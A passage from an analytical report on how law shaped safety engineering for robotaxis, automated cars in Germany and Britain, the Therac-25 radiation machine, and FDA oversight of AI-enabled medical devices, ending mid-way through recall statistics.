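California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but also hit her before stopping. Its software then misidentified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

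Pulling over after a minor crash is normally sensible because it clears the lane, but the software could not reliably recognise that someone was under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped after such a crash.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented information about the crash. Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash without making sure they knew about the dragging. An outside law firm later reported that staff had tried to rely on the video instead of explaining it, that internet problems had interrupted it, and that leaders had an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the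 robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Cruise had published safety reports too, and the state had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco less than two months before the crash. Neither the reports nor the approval prevented the software error. But the permit let the state stop the cars within weeks, without waiting for a lawsuit. It also made honesty about the crash a condition of operating, which a company's voluntary report does not.

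#### Waymo's crash record

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis covered in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo's count of its own crashes is fairly complete because NHTSA has required companies to report them since 2021. Crashes involving human drivers are harder to count. Waymo's researchers start with police reports from the cities where it operates, adjust for the areas where its cars drive most, and add an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The result depends partly on that estimate, but a modest error would not eliminate a gap of 82 per cent. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead and found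 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

The analysis is less informative about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would average about three deaths over the same distance. A difference of one or two could easily be luck. The comparison also mixes the quality of the driving with the age of the cars, since Waymo's cars are newer than average and have better brakes. And most of the miles were on city streets, so an excellent average could hide a problem that appears mainly on freeways.

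#### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction applies to both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems.

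Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted on a hazard before it had hurt anyone, which a court hearing injury claims could hardly have done. Its ban changed the operational design domain but left the city service running.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the DMV has no power outside California. The company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Because Waymo uses much the same software in every city, a problem on Californian freeways probably also exists on Texan ones. One state with a permit system can therefore influence engineering in states with almost no permit requirements.

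This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year over safety problems. The company had evidently returned to the freeways before its cars could reliably handle construction closures. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### Would they have done it anyway?

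Waymo's work is the best evidence in this industry that early law may be unnecessary. No federal rule required a safety case, yet the company developed one, published its method and built a service with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If Congress had written a detailed standard in 2012, it might have required a person ready to take over, an arrangement that failed in Tempe.

But Waymo still faced legal pressure. It needed permits in California, its most closely watched market, and it expected injury claims with no driver to share the blame. Shavell argues that liability gives a weaker incentive when the injurer can't pay or can't be held responsible, but neither applied to Waymo, whose parent, Alphabet, could afford the claims. A bad crash could also have ended the business, as one did at Cruise. Dawid and Muehlheusser's model would predict slow expansion and heavy investment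 in safety for such a company, though a cautious company might choose the same without any liability.

Uber faced the same federal law and had plenty of money and a reputation to lose. It still tested on public roads without a safety division, and removed the second person from its cars. Expected liability and bad publicity were evidently too distant to influence its managers until someone died. If Uber had been required to submit a safety plan with an application, it would have had to address safety before the first drive.

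Tesla had only a weak legal reason to limit how customers used Autopilot, because it could leave responsibility with them. General Motors was in the same position and chose stricter limits, so the law alone cannot have determined the design. Tesla's Cybercabs are a useful comparison because they have no driver who could be held responsible. If Tesla restricts where they go much more tightly than it restricted Autopilot, responsibility is a likely reason, although a car without a steering wheel would need tighter limits anyway. Germany and Britain passed laws naming who is responsible before such cars were common, rather than letting responsibility depend on which product a manufacturer chose to sell.

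## Automated driving in Germany and Britain: the responsible party named first

German and British lawmakers decided who would be legally responsible for a self-driving car before anyone could buy one. Germany amended its road traffic law in 2017 and 2021, and Britain passed Acts in 2018 and 2024. By late 2026, neither country had many cars that could drive without anyone watching the road.

| Date | Germany | Britain |
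|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | 2017 for cars whose driver may look away; 2021 for driverless vehicles | May 2024, but ministers cannot authorise a car until Parliament approves a set of safety principles |
| Safety standard usable | 2021 for slow motorway traffic; 2022 for driverless vehicles in approved areas | Not yet; a consultation on draft principles closed in September 2026 |
| Liability settled | 1909 for victims' claims; insurers still find it hard to recover money from manufacturers | 2018, in force from 2021 |
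| Large-scale deployment | Not yet | Not yet |

Engineers sort driving automation into levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over within seconds when the car signals. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, so it may not need a driver. Its automation works only in certain places or conditions.

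### Germany keeps its old rule on who pays

Since 1909 the keeper of a German car, usually its owner, has been strictly liable for the harm it does on the road. If a car in automated mode hits a cyclist, the cyclist does not have to show whether the driver, a sensor or the software failed. The keeper is exempt only in cases of force majeure, which does not normally include a technical fault. Keepers must have insurance, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer.

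Lawmakers kept this rule for automated cars and doubled the cap on compensation for injuries to €10 million. After paying a claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, says these attempts often fail because insurers have limited access to the data and struggle to prove a software fault. A new EU directive treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

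The 2017 amendment, which covers Level 3, lets drivers turn their attention away from traffic, but they must take over at once if the car signals them to or if they should have noticed that it can no longer drive safely by itself. The car must comply with traffic law, let the driver override it at any time, detect when a human needs to drive and give enough warning. It must also record when and where the automated system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. After a crash, that record helps establish whether the driver was at fault.

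The 2021 amendment allowed Level 4 vehicles and replaced the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch off the automated system or approve a manoeuvre, such as driving around a parked lorry, but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. A victim has to prove that the supervisor was negligent, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and check it every day before it sets off.

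Many of the functions the law requires cover failures of this arrangement. The vehicle must stop in the safest place it can find, with its hazard lights on, if it develops a serious fault, reaches the edge of its approved area or loses its radio link. It must also check each manoeuvre the supervisor orders and stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger someone. Engineers therefore cannot treat the remote human as the last safeguard, as Uber had treated the operator in Tempe. If a collision is unavoidable, the software must put human life first and may not choose between people based on their personal characteristics.

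A company that wants to run a driverless shuttle from a station to a hospital in Germany needs two main approvals. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and an authority in the state concerned approves the operating area. The second approval gives local officials a say over the route, but it also means a company may face different demands in each state. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, proposes letting one central authority, such as the KBA, approve all operating areas.

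The early law also favoured one kind of product. VDA's *Stellungnahme Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021), the carmakers' response to the draft, objected that the supervisor's and keeper's duties were written for shuttles and did not suit private cars that a person sometimes drives. A bus company can employ a supervisor and check its vehicles each morning much more easily than a family can.

### A rule with numbers in it

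The German law of 2017 permitted Level 3 driving only with a system that met international rules, and no such rules existed at the time. Audi had designed its 2017 A8 to drive itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but it never activated the feature. It gave up in April 2020, saying it could not get the system approved for a production car anywhere in the world. Two months later the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. Germany had settled jurisdiction and liability, but a finished design still could not be used on the road without a technical standard.

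Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021. It applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its main requirements are quite specific:

- The car must signal clearly when the driver has to take over, and must keep driving safely in the meantime. It also has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements.
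- If the driver has not responded after about ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum-risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
- A recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, demands a handover, starts an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a serious failure. It needs room for at least 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use.
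- The top speed was at first 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The rule even defines which collisions the car must avoid when another driver cuts in. Let *v* be the difference in speed between the two cars, in metres per second. As the other car enters the lane, the automated car must be able to avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than

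*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before full braking. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 30, the difference is 8.3 metres per second and the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The automated car must avoid a crash if the gap is longer, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An engineer can calculate this before building anything and then check it on a test track.

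The higher speed limit makes the handover much harder to engineer. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres during the ten seconds and another 35 while braking to a stop. At 130 km/h the figures are 361 and 163 metres. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car must therefore handle more than 500 metres of motorway by itself, instead of about 200.

Manufacturers took part in writing the UN rules, so Regulation 157 partly describes what they already planned to build. Audi had chosen the 60 km/h limit three years before it appeared in the regulation.

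### The wider UN rule

On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including driverless cars. Countries in the forum's 1958 agreement, among them Japan, Britain and the EU states, will apply the rules as UN Regulation 185 and recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted for a parallel text that each country may adopt, change or ignore, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

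The binding version was not yet in force in early December. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party expected January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date is more plausible, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation.

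A manufacturer must write a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft of the non-binding text, the manufacturer must state where and in what conditions the system works, and support its claims with simulations, track tests and road tests. It must also show that its simulations are credible. The authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests.

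The company must also have a safety management system, meaning set procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the car leaves service. Auditors must check that the system works. After launch, the company must monitor its cars, investigate dangerous events, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis.

The new rules contain far fewer numbers than Regulation 157. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark and would treat no single method as best. The working party was still revising the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

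This makes the rule more adaptable than a table of test speeds, and it should stay current for longer. But engineers can no longer get a simple answer by checking a design against the rule. Two approval authorities might judge the same safety case differently, although a country that recognizes the other's approval would have to accept the car. Unlike Waymo, though, a manufacturer under Regulation 185 will have to persuade someone outside the company with its safety case before the car goes on sale.

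### Britain decides who pays, then who answers

Britain settled liability first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, including the person in the driving seat. As in Germany, victims don't have to examine the software to get their money. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A policy may exclude owners' own injuries if they altered the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety.

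The 2018 Act applied only to cars that the government had listed as capable of driving themselves, and by 2024 it had listed none. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created a full system for authorising self-driving cars. A car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road, in the places and conditions its authorisation specifies.

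Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation named in a public register and responsible for how the car drives. The entity must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. If the car can travel with nobody ready to drive, a licensed operator must also deal with problems during the journey. *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the software company Wayve and Uber launched a supervised taxi service in London in September 2026. If they later removed the supervisors, Wayve might become the self-driving entity and Uber the operator, so each would know in advance which failures it had to prevent.

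A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the software jumps a red light, the user commits no offence. But the user must stay awake, fit to drive and ready to take over, and may not use a handheld phone. The user also remains responsible for insurance, loads, children's seat belts and parking, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The immunity covers only authorised systems, so it would not protect the operator of a test car like Uber's in Tempe.

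The government can act after a single traffic offence by the car, and it can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach. It can also change where a car may drive itself, as California did with Waymo. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers may be personally liable. Separate inspectors investigate crashes without assigning blame. Marketing that could make drivers think an assistance system is self-driving is also an offence, which might apply to a name like Tesla's "Full Self-Driving".

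#### The missing safety principles

The Act requires automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act also requires that road safety in Britain be better with automated cars than without them. It leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, and the government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved that statement.

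The British government first aimed to have the whole system working in 2026, but in 2025 it moved the target to the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. Its consultation on the safety principles ended on 9 September 2026. According to Lewis Silkin, a law firm, the ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather, interacting safely with emergency services and driving autonomously only within the system's designed limits.

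These are sensible aims, but an engineer could not use them to work out how large a gap a car must leave or how often it may make a mistake. ITS UK, an industry body, supported the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government appears not to have published its own response by early December.

Even the regulators' jurisdiction is not entirely settled. A driverless service that resembles a taxi needs a national permit and the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). In October 2026 the London Assembly's transport committee published a report on driverless services with a press release, London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026), subtitled "who's behind the wheel on Robocabs?". A company can therefore know who is responsible for a crash without knowing whether it may carry passengers.

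### What became of Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system approved under Regulation 157. The KBA approved it in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in Germany the following May as an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS. The driver could watch a film while the car drove itself on the motorway, but only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. The system did not work in roadworks, tunnels or bad weather.

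Mercedes promised to accept responsibility for faults in Drive Pilot, provided the driver had met the duty to take over when asked. Press reports at the time described the promise more broadly, as accepting legal responsibility for crashes while the system was on. In Germany the keeper's insurer would still have paid the victim first. But Mercedes could no longer answer a claim by saying that the driver should have been watching the road, as Tesla could with Autopilot.

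Mercedes engineered the car to match that responsibility, adding a lidar, microphones to detect sirens, and a sensor in the wheel well to detect a wet road. It also fitted backup steering, braking and power systems so that the car could stop by itself after a fault. These parts are expensive to add to a finished car, and are the kind of design change that early law should produce. General Motors had put strict limits on Super Cruise without a similar law, but its drivers still had to watch the road.

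Drive Pilot's speed limit is harder to attribute to the law. The UN raised the legal maximum to 130 km/h in January 2023, but Drive Pilot reached only 95 km/h, and only from 2025. At that speed it also had to follow another vehicle in the right-hand lane. Drive Pilot therefore operated below the legal maximum for most of its life. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* blames regulation for limiting such systems. That explanation is more convincing for the United States, where, according to Carscoops, Mercedes was still waiting for permission to exceed 60 km/h.

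In January 2026 Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class because too few customers wanted a system with so many restrictions, according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. BMW had sold a similar system, limited to 60 km/h, since 2024. In early 2026 it also announced that it would withdraw the system, citing weak demand and the cost of sensors and computers. Each option had cost about €6,000.

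Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a more capable Level 2 system that also works in cities and on country roads. The driver is always responsible when using it. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

### Did the early rules keep cars off the road?

By April 2026 the KBA had approved two Level 3 systems and no Level 4 vehicles for regular operation, though trials continued in Germany. Recorders in the German cars could help explain a particular crash. But nobody has published how many customers bought Level 3 or how far they drove with it, so outsiders could not calculate a crash rate. Waymo had by then built up a long driverless record under much less settled law.

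In 2024, the secretary of the UN working party defended settling the rules first by pointing out that regulators had done the same for electric and hydrogen vehicles, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Electric cars are the more encouraging example because they went on to sell in large numbers, while hardly anyone buys hydrogen cars despite the rules.

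Some of the delay does come from the law. EU type approval limits a manufacturer to selling 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission said in 2022 that it wanted experience with the first commercial vehicles before writing rules for larger numbers, but such a small market gives companies little reason to deploy those vehicles. Studies and companies reviewed by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages identified the lack of common international rules as the biggest obstacle. A carmaker needs to spread its development costs across many countries, so one country's early law removes only part of its uncertainty. Regulation 185 may therefore help more than either German amendment did.

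The law is only part of the explanation. Waymo had Alphabet's money and years of practice, and California required permits too. Mercedes and BMW withdrew systems that had already been approved, so legal uncertainty can't have been the main reason. There is also little sign that fear of damages was the main reason, since German insurers pay first and often fail to recover the money from manufacturers.

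A carmaker can, however, avoid most of the cost of Level 3 by leaving the driver responsible. Mercedes's Level 2 system works on more roads than Drive Pilot did, and the company does not have to prove that the system can drive safely without supervision. Naming a responsible party led manufacturers to design more cautiously when a system relieved the driver of responsibility, but it also gave them a reason to sell capable systems that did not.

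## Software in medical devices: authority first, engineering rules after accidents

Congress gave the FDA its first powers over medical devices in 1938 and greatly expanded them with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, when few devices contained software. The amendments let the agency sort devices by risk, require evidence before the riskiest ones could be sold, and set rules for factories. But the FDA had no binding rule on how companies should design a device, or its software, until 1997.

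| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | 1976 | The Medical Device Amendments greatly widened the powers over devices that the FDA had held since 1938, though Congress excluded some software in 2016 |
| Safety standard usable | 1997 to 2006 | The FDA's design controls took effect in 1997, and an international standard for device software followed in 2006 |
| Liability settled | 1996 and 2008 | The Supreme Court let injury claims proceed over a device cleared by comparison with an older one, then barred most claims over devices with premarket approval |
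| Large-scale deployment | 1980s for computer-controlled devices; about 2020 for AI | Software took over functions that hardware had performed; by 2026 the FDA had cleared more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices |

### The Therac-25

In late 1982, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

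The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used about 100 times as much current and fired the beam at a target, which converted it into X-rays that then passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The worst hazard was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

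An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from code for the Therac-6, a machine that produced only X-rays. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing.

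AECL's March 1983 hazard analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL left out programming errors because testing had supposedly reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without explaining the figure.

The FDA required only a premarket notification (510(k)), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. This works well enough for a product that has changed little, but it is much less likely to reveal the risks of a machine that does the same job as its predecessors without their safety hardware.

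A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | The suspected malfunction was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A switch on the turntable had failed |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | The machine could not have caused the injury |
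| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible; perhaps there was an electrical fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to about 25,000 | A software fault, once the hospital had reproduced it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of related complications.

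AECL could not reproduce the switch failure it blamed for the Hamilton accident, but it redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at Yakima cited that claim when they explained why they had not suspected an overdose.

#### Eight seconds

At Tyler, the operator typed *x* for X-rays when she meant *e* for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The accident then followed from how the program divided its work:

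1. The software had already accepted the first entry and begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. It should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays.
3. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
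4. No part of the program compared the turntable with the beam settings, so the machine fired an X-ray-strength beam with no target in the way.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, so AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, told them to type faster.

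The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed too low a dose because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. In the first Tyler accident, the operator pressed a key to continue and gave the patient a second dose. Minor faults were so common that a therapist elsewhere counted about 40 on some days.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the error had been blowing fuses whenever new students practised and edited entries in odd ways. Nobody was hurt, because the independent circuits kept the beam off. The same software fault rarely occurs in two machines with different safety hardware, and this case is strong evidence that removing the hardware turned a nuisance into a fatal hazard.

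The 1987 Yakima accident had a different cause. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter with a maximum of 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments.

#### How the FDA forced a correction

After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective under a radiation safety law and ordered AECL to write a corrective action plan for its approval.

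The first plan, in June, had six items. The FDA asked for a description of the software and a test plan, and AECL replied that no single test plan existed. The two were still exchanging revisions in January 1987, when the last patient received an overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager said changes that were planned but not yet installed would have prevented the overdose.

In February the FDA had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and the Canadian government did the same. The fifth and final revision of the plan, in July, added a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, hardware that checked the turntable independently, and clearer error messages. An FDA reviewer noticed that one set of AECL's test results appeared to show that a software fix did not work, but a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

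The FDA had little experience with software. One of its division directors wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the program could fail. But the agency did not need to find them all to require a circuit that would stop the beam whatever the program did. A regulator with limited technical knowledge can still improve a design if it can require a safeguard that is easier to check than the software.

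Canada's radiation regulator, by contrast, made good recommendations that AECL did not carry out. In November 1985, when it knew of only one accident, it asked for an independent check on the turntable and told AECL to make dose-rate faults stop the treatment completely. Both changes were still pending when the Tyler accidents happened.

Liability did not lead to a prompt investigation either. The Marietta patient sued in November 1985, but AECL did not investigate her accident at the time and later settled.

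The new hardware is an exception to the prediction that late intervention mostly produces warnings and software updates. But AECL had only eleven machines to modify, and their users were pressing for the changes. Some hospitals had already added their own safety hardware.

### From recalls to design controls

The FDA's 1978 manufacturing rule covered how companies made devices but not how they designed them, so a factory could comply while making a device with a dangerous design. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) cites a study of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989, in which about 44 per cent of the quality problems came from design. Design errors also caused over 90 per cent of software failures between 1983 and 1991, generally because companies had not validated the software before routine production.

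Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which let the FDA regulate design. Congress also required hospitals to report serious incidents, which previously only manufacturers and importers had to do. According to Leveson and Turner, a study by Congress's audit office had found that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

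The design controls took effect in June 1997, 21 years after the Medical Device Amendments. For the first year, inspectors could comment on a company's design work but not penalise the company for it, partly because they were still learning how to inspect it. The FDA was also short of resources. MD&DI's *Validation of FDA's New Quality System Inspection Technique* lists shrinking budgets and more complex products among the agency's reasons for redesigning inspections at about that time.

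It is hard to tell how much the controls improved safety. FDA training material lists design and software among the most frequent causes of recalls between 2003 and 2012. But far more devices contained software by then, so safety per device may still have improved.

### What a team must now produce

The standard IEC 62304, published in 2006, sets out how to develop and maintain medical software. Engineers assign the software to class A if a failure could not cause injury, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. Class C requires the most detailed design and testing. In the original edition, engineers had to assume that the software would fail, so they could not use an estimate like AECL's one in 100 billion. They may assign a lower class if something outside the software reduces the risk, such as a hardware interlock of the kind that AECL removed.

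The FDA recognises IEC 62304 but does not require it. Its binding rule demands documented design work, which for a new radiation machine might include these entries for a single hazard:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard file | A full-strength beam reaches the patient without the target in place and could kill |
| Safeguard | A circuit independent of the software blocks the beam if the turntable is in the wrong position |
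| Requirement | The beam must not start unless the turntable matches the selected treatment, including after a correction |
| Design | The circuit diagram and the part of the program that reads the turntable sensors |
| Test | Correct the treatment type at many different speeds, then repeat with the software check disabled |
| Result and review | The outcome, the software version, and approval by someone not directly responsible for that part of the design |

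Engineers link these records so that a reviewer can trace the hazard to its test and back. If someone changes the program, the links show which tests to repeat. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* calls the written requirements the baseline for all later checks. The FDA found that software caused 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Of those 242, 79 per cent came from changes made after the product was first released.

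On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its quality requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) describes the two sets of requirements as "substantially similar". An agency spokesperson told RAPS that the old rule mentioned risk management explicitly only under design, whereas the new one includes it throughout (*FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition*).

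Inspectors may now read a company's internal audits, which the old rule exempted from inspection. This could help them learn about problems earlier, but companies may write less candid audits if they expect a regulator to read them. The FDA considers the extra burden small because manufacturers already give such records to other regulators.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Companies often want to retrain an AI model on new data after they have sold it. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new submission to the FDA, but a predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve a limited set of changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment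 of their benefits and risks.

One of the agency's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original version detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. The manufacturer must then be 95 per cent confident that the new version detects at least 87 per cent.

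If the new version detects a share *p* of *n* emergencies in the test data, the lower end of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

*p* − 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Suppose the update detects 181 of 200 cases, or 90.5 per cent. The lower end of the confidence interval is 86.4 per cent, so the company may not release the update, even though it scored slightly better than the original. If it detects 905 of 1,000, the lower end is 88.7 per cent and it passes. The company can then release it without asking the FDA again, provided that false alarms have also fallen by a statistically significant amount and the company has followed the rest of the protocol.

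In the FDA example, the manufacturer compares every update with the original version. If it compared each update only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 percentage points and pass, and the device's detection rate for emergencies would fall from 90 to 80 per cent. In its guidance, the FDA also asks how the company will keep its test data separate from development. If a team tries 20 models on the same test data and releases the best one, that model may have scored highest only by chance.

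If the retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer must file a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no test for it. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal.

These plans give engineers a usable rule during design, as Europe's risk score does for drones. They also reduce the FDA's work on each update. But the FDA does not see the results before an update reaches patients, so it depends on the company's honesty and on later inspections.

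### Do clinical tests prevent recalls?

The FDA cannot read a trained model's reasoning, just as it could not find every fault in the Therac-25's program. It can ask for a clinical study, which tests whether the device works on patients without anyone needing to understand the model. But most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective study. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that when each device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one, gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next.

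*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the AI devices it examined. For a quarter of the devices, companies stated that they had not done such a study. Most of the studies used past data, and only 2 per cent were randomised trials.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, 182 times in all, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical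 specialty and company type.

Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

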